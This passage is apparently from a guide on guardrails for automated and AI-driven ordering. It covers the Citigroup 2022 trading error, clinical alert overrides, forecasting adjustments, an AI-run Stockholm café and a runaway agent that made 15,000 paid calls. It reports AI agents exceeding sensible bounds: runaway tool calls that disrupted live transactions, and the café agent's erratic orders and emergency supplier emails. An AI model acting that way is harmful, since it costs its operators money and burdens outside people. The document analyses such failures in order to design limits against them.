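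3. At 8:56, a window opened with 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks. It showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down, and chose to override.
4. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the orders. A second window gave the total value of the other 291 as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
5. The orders went to an algorithm that sells shares in small portions over the day. Automatic controls suspended many of them while it was trading.
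6. At 9:07, the trader opened a risk report to check a colleague's entry, saw that something was wrong, and cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10.

By then, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The regulators' figures for the amount that got through differ because they refer to different stages.

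| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

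The Prudential Regulation Authority's summary gives $196 billion as the amount sent to the algorithm. The FCA's press release gives $189 billion, and lists the blocked amount as $255 billion, which is the $248 billion plus the $7 billion.

### Limits on the parts but not on the total

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, only a soft limit of $100 million. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit in 2013, and in 2022 it was $4 billion, which would have cancelled all 349 orders. The warning for London's soft limit was the one most relevant to the mistake, but it was at the bottom of the list. Because of the failed data feed, it didn't show how far the basket was above the limit, only a message that the software could not find the total.

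The existing hard limits applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The intended orders averaged about $166,000 each, so the value limit was roughly 12,000 times that average. The mistake multiplied every order by about 7,700, so only the larger ones exceeded the limit. Citigroup later cut the value limit to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on the total in London.

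A limit on the total can be much tighter than the limits on its parts, because high orders for some products usually coincide with low orders for others. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 products whose orders vary as much as those for paint, with a coefficient of variation of 1.5. If the orders are similar in size and vary independently, the coefficient for the total is 1.5 ÷ √100, or 0.15. A limit of 1.5 times the usual total is then more than three standard deviations above the mean, whereas the same limit on paint alone would often stop normal orders. The calculation fails in weeks such as the one before Christmas, when orders for most products rise together.

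### How the trader found the mistake

Citigroup had staff to watch for such orders. The trading system sent them 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The usual team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not pass the alerts on. While the market fell, they phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. Software filtered out all but eight of the alerts meant for a second monitoring team. That team sent an email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

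The trader found the mistake because the risk report showed a position of $800 million in one direction when the trader expected about $1.1 billion in the other. The trader had also checked a number against an expectation in step 2, but that number was only the typed entry with a minus sign. A useful confirmation has to come from a separate calculation. If the wholesaler's software asks the buyer to confirm "600", it repeats the model's mistake, but if it converts the order and asks about "7,200 units", the buyer has a chance to notice.

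Even showing the correct total may not prevent an error. The second window showed $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader wanted to sell. Someone who has just dismissed 711 warnings may treat the next window as another formality, so the largest errors need a limit that the same person can't override.

### Dose limits in hospitals

Many hospitals use infusion pumps that compare the dose a nurse enters with limits stored for each drug. The nurse can override a warning at a soft limit, but has to change or cancel the infusion at a hard limit. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9 percent of soft-limit warnings and 97.8 percent of the warnings that appear when someone changes the rate of an infusion by a large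 percentage.

Hard limits accounted for about 7 percent of all alerts but 68 percent of the "good catches". The researchers, who work for the pump maker Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, whether or not the original dose was wrong, so the 68 percent is weaker evidence for hard limits than it looks. They also had no information on whether the overrides were appropriate.

Some hard limits prevent serious mistakes. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) draws on three years of data from a newborn intensive care unit, with more than 370,000 infusion starts. The pumps stopped 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some by as much as 29 times. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were genuine discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have set a high rate to fill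 the tubing quickly. At the soft maximum, staff overrode 79 percent of warnings but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions.

Doctors see similar warnings when they prescribe drugs. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied warnings about doses at least 5 percent above the recommended maximum in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Prescribers overrode 1,418 of 1,525 warnings, or 93 percent. Two reviewers judged 88.8 percent of these overrides appropriate, using criteria that specialists had agreed on in advance. Only 15 of the overrides involved obvious typing errors, such as an extra zero.

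The prescribers wrongly overrode 159 warnings and heeded 107. Even if all 107 were justified, they heeded only about 40 percent of the justified warnings (107 of 266). At least 83 percent of all warnings were unnecessary, much as one would expect when errors are rare.

The study is less convincing on harm. It reports 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, but the first group had only one event and the second had ten. The rates also leave out orders that never reached the patient, perhaps because a pharmacist or nurse caught them. Including all overrides gives rates of about 0.6 and 0.8 per 100, so the inappropriate overrides no longer have the higher rate.

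*Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) provides stronger evidence. It covered 2,448 overrides of warnings about doses, allergies, drug interactions, kidney function and risks to older patients. Reviewers judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential adverse events followed 16.5 percent of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7 percent of the appropriate ones. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of this gap.

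*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that prescribers overrode between 82 and 96.8 percent of dose warnings. Reviewers judged between 43.9 and 88.8 percent of these overrides appropriate. Both extremes of this second range come from intensive care units at the same hospital in overlapping periods, so the share judged appropriate depends heavily on which warnings a study includes.

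### What happens when overriding is difficult

A company could respond to these numbers by making warnings harder to override. Strom and colleagues tested this at the University of Pennsylvania with two drugs, a blood thinner and an antibiotic, that can cause bleeding when a patient takes both. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. For one group, the software blocked the second drug unless the clinician certified the need for it by a deliberately inconvenient method. The other group had the hospital's usual intervention by a pharmacist.

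Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 percent of alerts in the first group and 13.5 percent in the second. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed, though Penn Medicine reports that none of them was harmed. The board had originally rejected the study because the benefit seemed too obvious to justify a control group.

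Most warnings have had better results. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported improved prescribing. The review calls the four delays in the Pennsylvania trial clinically important.

People also find ways around limits. In the unit that Melton and colleagues studied, nurses ran 13 percent of infusions in a basic mode without dose limits, partly because the pump's list did not include all the fluids they used. Similarly, a buyer who can't get an urgent order past the wholesaler's software might phone the supplier and avoid every check. The wholesaler should therefore provide a quick way to get an exception approved, and it should count the orders that bypass the system.

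### Planners who change forecasts

In many companies, software forecasts demand and planners then adjust the result. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared forecasts before and after planners' adjustments at four companies. At three of them, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse.

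A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion. If the software forecasts 50 cases and a planner raises this to 80 for a promotion, the change adds information. If the planner raises it to 52 because last week was busy, the forecast probably already includes that week's sales.

In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners at the four companies made too many adjustments, and ask whether it would matter if they made half as many. But banning adjustments would also block the useful ones. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, a study of a consumer goods manufacturer, found that planners' adjustments reduced the average forecast error by about 10 percent.

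For the wholesaler, these results support asking buyers about a few unusual orders instead of inviting them to adjust every order. Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. When an order exceeds an upper limit, the buyer has to judge whether demand will be as high as the model predicts, and an optimistic buyer may say yes too often. The study did not test this directly, because its planners were changing forecasts on their own initiative, not judging high ones.

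### A classroom test of AI advice

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the InventoryBench researchers report a classroom experiment that tested whether people can improve an AI system's orders. The 69 participants managed the stock of real products in up to three games each. They worked in a different way in each game, and the researchers assigned the combinations at random. Scores use the InventoryBench scale, which has a maximum of 1.

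| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 |
| AI alone, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the AI's order and reasons | 0.534 |
| AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice scored about 11 percent higher than the AI alone. Those who could only give general guidance every four periods did no better than the AI alone. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and chance would be unlikely to produce an advantage as large as the first arrangement had over the other four.

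This average doesn't prove that anyone did better with the AI than both they and the AI could do separately. Weak players might have copied the AI while strong players ignored it. The researchers could not observe the same person playing the same game with and without the AI, but they derived a minimum for the share of people who truly benefited:

share who benefit ≥ F₁(t) − F₂(t), for any score t

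F₁(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's score is at most t. F₂(t) is the share who score at most t when they work with the AI. For example, if 70 percent of people would get no more than 0.5 from either their own score or the AI's, but only 40 percent score 0.5 or less when they work with the AI, at least 30 percent must have benefited from working with it. The highest minimum shares the researchers could establish for the three games were 30, 36 and 60 percent.

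Participants often departed from the AI's advice just after a jump in demand. When orders for one product began to disappear in transit, they ordered more than the AI recommended, because it did not always detect the losses. For a blazer, they ordered less in summer and more as autumn approached. These changes required no secret information. They helped because the people and the AI made different mistakes when considering the same kinds of evidence, and one could catch the other's.

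The participants had favourable conditions. They managed one product at a time, read the AI's reasons and weren't interrupted by hundreds of false alarms. The experiment also had no limit or warning, since participants reviewed every order. A buyer with 1,000 products could not work this way, and a stronger model might leave less for people to correct. The researchers cite an analysis of earlier studies in which teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone.

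### When a review adds more than a click

A buyer who sees only the proposed number and past orders has the same information as the limit check. To add anything, the buyer needs either information the check leaves out, such as a promotion or a lost delivery, or enough time to reason about the order independently.

Too many warnings use up the time people have to review them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these warnings in three years overrode 90.5 percent of them, compared with an average of 70 percent for the others. Reviewers judged 29 percent of a sample of the overrides appropriate. The comparison doesn't prove that the number of warnings caused the overrides, because a prescriber who keeps prescribing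 the same drug after each warning will also trigger more of them.

A company can remove many warnings without raising its limits. In the Boston study of high doses, 429 of the 1,418 overrides involved continuous infusions, and all but three of those overrides were appropriate. The researchers recommended removing the warnings for infusions that followed the hospital's own guidelines. In the newborn unit, one patient caused 75 percent of one month's alerts. The wholesaler could skip the warning for promotions that a manager has already approved, and combine repeated warnings about one product into a single message.

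The message should put the most important fact first. After a trade in 2018 that cost Citigroup $2.7 million, the bank found that its monitoring software did not rank alerts by value, so staff worked through them in sequence. For the order of 600 cases, the wholesaler's software could display "7,200 units, $12,000. The usual order is about 600 units, $1,000." Before showing the model's figure, it could ask the buyer to type how many units the wholesaler needs, instead of offering an "OK" button. The buyer would then have to form an expectation, like the one the Citigroup trader had when opening the risk report.

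Someone also has to be responsible for the response to a warning. In the Boston study, prescribers gave a reason for only 22.9 percent of their overrides, most commonly "Will monitor". Requiring a reason every time would probably produce more vague answers like this, so the wholesaler could require one only above the second limit and check a sample of the reasons against later sales. A different person should approve the largest orders, and buyers should not be able to raise their own limits. At Citigroup, equity derivatives traders changed a maximum order value 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the bank's policy required.

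The override rate alone doesn't show whether reviews are useful. Suppose the wholesaler's software issues 100 warnings, 17 of them about orders that are wrong, and two buyers each approve 90 of the orders. The first approves all 83 correct orders and 7 wrong ones, catching the other 10 errors. The second approves 75 correct orders and 15 wrong ones, about the same result as approving 90 percent at random, and so catches two errors and delays eight correct orders. The wholesaler can tell the two buyers apart only by finding out afterwards which orders were wrong. If a buyer does no better than chance, the wholesaler should reduce the number of warnings or give the buyer better information. Until that works, it should rely on a hard limit and a safe fallback order.

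## Which mistakes does an upper limit miss?

Even a hard limit stops only orders that are too large. It lets through an order for the wrong product, an order that is too small, or three copies of the same order, and it can't catch an order that the system failed to send. An AI-run café in Stockholm made most of these mistakes within a few months.

### The café's mistakes

Andon Labs, the company that stocked Anthropic's office shop, opened the café in April 2026. An AI agent nicknamed Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini model, hired the baristas, signed supplier contracts and ordered the stock. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* and Brooks describe many of its early purchases. The baristas displayed the oddest on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

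| Mistake | Would a limit on the size of each order have caught it? |
|---|---|
| 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves | Yes, but a new café has no past orders from which to compute one |
| Far too much bread on some days | Yes, once the café had a few weeks of sales |
| 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove | No, because even a dozen would have been useless |
| 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that no dish used | Perhaps, but a smaller order would have been just as wrong |
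| Ten orders to one supplier in 48 hours | Not if each order was small enough |
| No bread after a missed deadline | No, because there was no order to check |

Andon Labs thinks the agent probably forgot its earlier orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This explanation fits the ten orders in 48 hours well, but not the eggs, because ordering them was a mistake even the first time. It also doesn't fit the canned tomatoes, which the agent bought because fresh ones spoiled too quickly.

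By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the business. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit that month, when the agent was now checking the stock down to the last box but had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. The café had 18,486 kronor left of its 300,000 (about $28,000), although much of the money had gone on setting it up.

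The shortages continued after Andon Labs upgraded to a newer OpenAI model. The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 reports in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) that the agent had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste. In November, the only food on sale was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and lunch customers walked out. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days.

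The mistakes had therefore changed from ordering too much to ordering too little. The new models may have caused this, but the evidence comes from a few days of visits, and no second café kept the old model for comparison. An upper limit would not have prevented any of the later shortages.

### A normal quantity of the wrong thing

A café that serves breakfast could easily use 120 eggs in a week. To catch this order, the software would have needed data on what the kitchen could do with eggs. It could compare each order with a list of the ingredients in every dish and hold any item that no dish uses.

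Someone has to keep such a list up to date, and the list gets in the way when the café wants to try something new. A person who knows the kitchen should approve each new dish. If the agent could extend the list by itself, it could add an omelette to the menu and then order the eggs. When the baristas told the agent they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

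An upper limit misses wrong quantities that look normal. Suppose the wholesaler has 40 cases on the shelf, but its database shows none. The AI system expects to sell 50 cases, so it orders 50 when 10 would be enough. Since 50 is exactly the average of past orders, every limit formula based on those orders allows it. The 70-case limit still caps the damage, because no single order can add more than 70 unwanted cases.

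The wholesaler would have to count the cases on the shelf to catch this error, because a second calculation from the same database would also give 50. At five minutes per product, counting 1,000 products takes 83 hours, too many to do every week. Counting 50 products a week takes about four hours, but an error could then go unnoticed for up to 20 weeks. Starting with the products that cost most to overstock would make better use of the time.

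### Orders that are too small

Confusing cases with units can also make an order too small. Suppose another of the wholesaler's suppliers takes orders in single units. The wholesaler needs 50 cases, or 600 units, but the system enters 50, so the wholesaler receives just over four cases and soon runs out.

A lower limit set at the wholesaler's smallest past order, 40 cases, would stop the order for four. However, a correct new order is as likely to be the smallest of thirteen as the largest, so setting limits at both the past minimum and the past maximum doubles the false-stop rate from 1 in 13 to 2 in 13, or about 15 percent.

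A lower limit of the mean minus three standard deviations, about 24 cases, would still catch the order for four cases and cause far fewer false stops. But this formula doesn't work for paint, because it gives a limit of minus 175 cases. The wholesaler ordered no paint in three of the last twelve weeks, so even an order of zero can be correct.

For products like this, the wholesaler can check total stock instead of order size. The software adds up the stock on hand, the orders on the way and the new order, then compares the total with expected sales until the next chance to restock. If the wholesaler has 15 cases, expects to sell 50 and orders only 4, it will be 31 cases short. This check also needs an accurate stock count, and it can't predict when a contractor will start a large paint job.

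### Orders that nobody sends

A limit check runs only when the system proposes an order, so it can't catch a failure to order. The café's agent missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and then placed expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on a day off to receive it.

To catch missing orders, the software needs a clock and a list of deadlines. An hour before each deadline, it could check for unordered products that will run out before the next delivery, then alert a person or send last week's order. Repeating last week's order is fairly safe for bread, since 20 unwanted loaves at $4 each waste $80, whereas a café without bread can't sell sandwiches. Repeating the order is less safe for anything the café has deliberately stopped buying.

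An alert would probably not have brought back the pastries, because the agent had decided not to order them. It may have based that decision on what it could measure. The records show unsold buns as waste but don't show customers who left without buying anything.

Avoiding all waste is usually the wrong goal. If a bun costs the café 10 kronor and sells for 40, ordering one more is worthwhile whenever the chance of selling it is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent. The café should therefore expect leftover buns on about three days out of four. A person could set a minimum number of buns for each day, and the baristas could note when customers ask for something that isn't there. The café would then throw away more food, and the baristas would have one more task at lunchtime.

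### Three orders of 60 cases

Suppose the wholesaler needs 60 cases this week and its limit is 70 cases per order. The agent orders 60 on Monday but keeps no record of the order, so it orders 60 again on Tuesday and Wednesday. Each order is below the limit, so all three go out, and the wholesaler receives 180 cases.

A rolling total prevents repeated orders that each pass the upper limit. Before sending an order, the software adds it to the orders sent in the last seven days and compares the sum with a second limit, say 100 cases. Monday's order brings the total to 60 and passes. Tuesday's would bring it to 120, so the software holds it. Because Tuesday's order never went out, the total is still 60 on Wednesday, and the software holds the third order too. The wholesaler receives the 60 cases it needs.

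The total has to cover a rolling window. If it restarted every Monday, the agent could order 60 cases on Sunday and another 60 the next morning. But a window of exactly seven days can make the software hold a correct order. If the wholesaler normally orders 60 cases at 9 a.m. on Mondays and one week orders at 8:50, the previous order is still in the window, so the total reaches 120 and the software holds the second order. A six-day window avoids this, though it lets through a repeated order that comes a full week later.

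The software must keep its own record of the orders it has sent, so that it still works when the agent forgets them. It should subtract a cancelled order only after the supplier has confirmed the cancellation. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the café's agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel its mistakes. If the software subtracted an order as soon as the agent asked to cancel it, the agent could order again while the first delivery was already on its way.

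A rolling total can also stop a correct order. If the wholesaler orders 60 cases on Monday and a customer unexpectedly buys most of them on Wednesday, a correct second order for 45 brings the total to 105, so someone has to approve the second order.

Even a limit on the total quantity misses some repeated orders. Ten orders of 6 cases add up to the 60 the wholesaler needs, but the wholesaler pays for ten deliveries. The café's ten orders in 48 hours cost $106 in delivery fees, or about $10.60 each, so a single order might have saved about $95. The software could hold the third order to the same supplier within a week and offer to combine it with the next one. For an urgent order, that delay could cost more than the delivery fee.

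### Many products, one budget

A limit on each order misses orders for different products that are each reasonable but together cost too much. The Citigroup basket, for example, had limits on each share but no hard limit on the total. A limit on the combined value of all orders over a day or a week would catch this mistake.

A limit on total spending blocks the order that would exceed it, which may be the one the company needs most. Suppose a café has a weekly budget of $1,000, and its agent spends $950 on gloves, trash bags and coconut milk by Tuesday. On Wednesday, the software refuses a $100 bread order, even though it is the week's only sensible purchase. The café could reserve $400 of the budget for bread, milk and coffee. The agent could then spend at most $600 on everything else, and would sometimes have to wait for a person's approval even when part of the reserve was unspent.

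A value limit would also miss an order for 6,000 napkins at two cents each, because $120 is an ordinary amount for a café to pay a supplier.

### The first order of a new product

The café had no past orders to compare with its 6,000 napkins, but it could have estimated how long they would last. If it expects 50 customers a day and each uses two napkins, it needs 100 a day, so 6,000 would last 60 days. With a limit of 30 days' supply, or 3,000 napkins, the software would hold the order. The estimate can be rough. Even with 90 customers a day, the limit would be 5,400 napkins and the software would still hold the order.

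The number of days should depend on the product. Thirty days' supply is reasonable for napkins but far too much for bread. The café would also have to allow for pack size, because if the supplier sells napkins only in boxes of 6,000, the choice is between one box and none.

If nobody can estimate how much of a product a business will use, a person can approve the first order of it. This might mean a few approvals a week in an established company. In a new café, every product is new, so a person would have to approve everything the agent buys in the first week. That may be worth the extra work, since a person would have seen the orders for the 6,000 napkins, the eggs and the canned tomatoes before they went to the supplier.

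### Fifteen thousand paid calls

None of these checks covers the cost of running the agent itself. According to Tuutti, on many days the café paid at least as much for its AI model as it earned in revenue. Each payment is tiny, but an agent can make thousands of them in an hour.

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts an extreme case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company, Mandiant. A financial company's agent for correcting account discrepancies came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live transactions, all without an attacker being involved.

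The average call cost about $3.33, so a limit on the cost of each call would have had to be very low to stop any of them. A limit on the total cost would have worked much better. With a $500 budget for the task, the agent would have stopped after about 150 calls, which would have taken less than a minute at an average of more than four calls a second.

Churchill, whose company runs AI agents, recommends checking both a total budget and a cap on the number of calls in a given time before every call. The cap slows the agent down even if the budget is too high. At 10 calls a minute, the agent could have spent only about $2,000 in an hour, which would have given someone more time to notice. The cap would also slow down a legitimate task that needs many calls, such as closing the accounts at the end of a year.

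A budget for a task is hard to set because the same kind of task can take very different amounts of work. Inc. Russia, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes a test in which two Google models had to analyse a frame from a video. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 85 steps and cost about $1. The lighter Gemini 3 Flash took 952 steps, cost $14 and failed. Each step cost between one and two cents for both models, so the cost of a single step didn't show which attempt was going wrong. Gemini 3 Flash stopped because it reached a limit on the amount of text it could process. A $5 budget would have stopped it sooner and still been well above what Gemini 3.1 Pro spent.

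Companies also struggle to predict their total spending on AI. In a survey cited by Inc. Russia, only 11 percent of 396 organisations had forecast it to within 10 percent. Mavvrik, one of the firms behind the survey, sells tools for managing AI costs, so it benefits from that result. But if forecasts are often wrong, budgets based on them will sometimes stop useful work.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If it has moved money out of one account but not yet into another, the books no longer balance. The company could let the agent propose corrections without making them, and apply them only when the set is complete, but then a person or another program has to apply every correction. Churchill also recommends this approach because it would have kept the agent from disrupting real transactions. A spending limit alone would only have shortened the disruption.

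A simpler rule would have addressed the original fault by making the agent stop and ask for help after the same tool had failed three times on the same record. The agent would then sometimes ask for help with a temporary fault when a fourth attempt would have succeeded.

### Limits on price cuts

An upper limit on a price protects customers from a mistaken increase but doesn't prevent a mistaken cut. A minimum price can stop a shop from accidentally offering a $200 jacket for $20, but it can also keep prices high when they ought to fall.

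In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They mainly alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, that the software used this data to recommend prices, and that the landlords competed less as a result. The Justice Department also objected to features that limited price decreases.

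RealPage denied breaking the law. It said that its software recommended lower rents as well as higher ones and that landlords were free to reject any recommendation. In November 2025, the two sides proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the terms required RealPage to:

- remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing landlords;
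- stop using competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and train its models only on such data that was at least 12 months old;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court.

The settlement doesn't establish that a limit on price cuts is illegal by itself, since most of the case was about sharing data. But such a limit can cost tenants money. Suppose the market rent for a flat falls from $2,000 to $1,800 a month, and the landlord's software allows any increase but lowers the monthly rent by at most $20 each week. The rent takes ten weeks to reach $1,800. A tenant who signs a one-year lease after five weeks pays $1,900 a month, or $1,200 more over the year than at the market rent. If the market then recovers, the software can raise the rent to $2,000 at once.

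The limit on rent cuts raises rents on average even when the market doesn't move. Suppose the right rent is $2,000, and the model recommends $2,100 half the time and $1,900 the other half. Its recommendations average $2,000, so the model has no bias. If the current rent is $2,000 and the software cuts it by at most $50, the resulting rents are $2,100 and $1,950. They average $2,025, so the limit adds a bias of $25 in the landlord's favour.

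A landlord can guard against gross errors without delaying ordinary rent cuts. For example, the software could hold any new rent that is less than half the current one. That would catch $200 entered instead of $2,000 but let a cut from $2,000 to $1,800 take effect immediately. The landlord would accept more risk from smaller mistakes. If the software recommended $1,500 when the right rent was $1,800, the rule would miss the error and the landlord would lose $3,600 over a one-year lease.

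An upper limit on orders can also miss the work that mistakes create for other people. If the café's agent orders too much and then cancels, the café may lose very little, but the supplier's staff have to deal with the emergency emails, and a limit based on the café's spending doesn't measure their time. Willison argues that a person should approve any action by an agent that affects people outside the experiment. The ten orders in 48 hours would have needed five approvals a day, or ten minutes' work at two minutes each. If the agent also needed approval for every email to suppliers, officials and job applicants, a person would have to do much of the work the café had given to the agent.

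## What happens to limits when demand or behaviour changes?

A limit computed from past orders affects the next order, which in turn affects the next limit. Suppose the wholesaler's limit is its largest order in the last twelve weeks plus 20 percent, which comes to 84 cases. A large new customer arrives, and the wholesaler needs 120 cases every week. The AI system correctly recommends 120 from the first week. The software could clip each order to the limit, or block it and order the usual 50 cases.

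| Week | Limit if the software clips | Cases ordered | Limit if it blocks and orders 50 | Cases ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 50 |
| 2 | 100.8 | 100.8 | 84 | 50 |
| 3 | 121 | 120 | 84 | 50 |
| 8 | 144 | 120 | 72 | 50 |
| 12 | 144 | 120 | 60 | 50 |

With clipping, the order for 84 cases becomes the new maximum and raises the limit by 20 percent, so supply catches up with demand in the third week. The wholesaler is about 55 cases short in total. With blocking, no large order enters the history, so the limit can't rise, and it falls once the old orders for 70 and 60 cases leave the reference window. If the wholesaler kept its whole history, the limit would stay at 84, and it would still be 70 cases short every week.

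With clipping, supply takes ln(D ÷ M) ÷ ln(1 + g) weeks, rounded up, to catch up with demand, where D is the new demand, M is the old maximum and g is the margin. It would catch up in the sixth week with a margin of 10 percent, but never without a margin, because a clipped order would only equal the old maximum.

### A repeated error

Clipping is much worse if the large recommendations are wrong. Suppose the wholesaler still needs only 50 cases a week, but its stock count is stuck at zero and the AI system confuses cases with units, so it recommends 600 every week. The software orders 84 cases, then about 101, then 121, with each order 20% larger than the last. In the tenth week, it orders 70 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 433 cases. By then the wholesaler has received about 2,180 cases and needed only 500. In the twelfth week, the limit passes 600 and the software places the mistaken order in full.

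For the first three weeks, the orders are almost the same as when demand really rose. Only the original recommendations (120 or 600) and the sales figures would show the difference.

The wholesaler can contain the damage by capping the limit itself. If the limit can't rise above 140 cases without a person's approval, the repeated error adds at most 90 unwanted cases a week, and the correct orders for 120 still go through in the third week.

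### Demand that leaves no record

Sales data can also understate demand. If customers want 120 cases and the wholesaler has 84, its records show sales of 84. A forecasting program that treats sales as demand will recommend too little the following week, and the limit will appear appropriate.

Such a limit can even push sales down. Suppose a shop sells 30 loaves of bread on quiet days and could sell 70 on busy days, and the two are equally common. Average demand is 50. The shop limits each day's order to 1.2 times average sales, so the first limit is 60, and the shop sells 60 loaves on busy days instead of 70. Average sales fall to 45, which lowers the limit to 54. The shop then sells 54 loaves on busy days, and the next limit is about 50. The limit settles at 45 loaves, although demand never changed. A limit of 1.4 times average sales would have started at 70 and stayed there.

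*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) describes how airlines can get into the same kind of spiral. An airline may use past sales of expensive tickets to decide how many seats to keep for them. But some customers who would have paid the high fare buy a cheap ticket if one is available. The airline then underestimates demand for expensive tickets, keeps fewer seats for them and offers more cheap ones, which reduces expensive sales further. Cooper and colleagues trace the spiral to the airline's incorrect assumptions about its customers, so more data of the same kind would not stop it.

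Tests of AI ordering often let the AI see demand that went unmet. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, for example, the agents could see how much customers wanted even when the product was out of stock. A real shop usually knows only what it sold, so its forecasts and limits may adapt more slowly to a change in demand than the study's results suggest.

### Correcting the history

An obvious correction is to leave clipped orders out of the history. On its own, this creates the same trap as blocking, since only orders below the limit remain and the limit can't rise. The wholesaler also has to put something in their place:

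1. Save the original recommendation and mark it as clipped or blocked.
2. Leave the reduced order out of the calculation of the next limit.
3. Once the week's sales are known, have a buyer decide what the right order would have been, and enter that number.
4. Mark any week in which stock ran out, and estimate the missed sales.

If a buyer confirms the first recommendation for 120 cases, the limit rises to 144 in the second week, and the wholesaler is short by 36 cases in total instead of 55. If the recommendation is for 600 cases, the buyer enters 50 and the limit does not change.

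The estimate in step 4 can be simple. If the wholesaler sold all 84 cases in the first three days of a five-day week, demand for the whole week was probably around 84 ÷ 3 × 5 = 140 cases. This estimate will be too high if customers came early because they expected a shortage.

### Spring 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic changed demand for many products at once. Canadian grocery sales were 40 percent higher in mid-March 2020 than a year earlier, according to Statistics Canada figures cited by McGill University's Delve. That is an average across all groceries, so sales of some products must have risen much more.

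When the pandemic began, automated planning relied on historical data that no longer reflected demand. In *Forecast configuration guidelines to cope with hoarding and out of stocks*, SAP told retailers in March 2020 that the usual planning methods had stopped working and that people had to intervene manually. It recommended different responses for different product categories and locations, because demand was surging for some products and collapsing for others. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon, Walmart Vie For Consumer Loyalty Amid Supply Chain Pain*, a Walmart supply chain manager said the company's models used historical data, and there was none for a pandemic like this.

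In late April 2020, the University of Warwick and the planning software company Blue Yonder surveyed 105 retailers in Europe, Asia and the Americas. According to *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* (2020), demand fluctuated for 75 to 80 percent of products, and 58 percent of the retailers needed a high degree of manual intervention. Retailers coped slightly better when demand fell than when it rose. Blue Yonder, which sells automation, used the results to argue for more of it.

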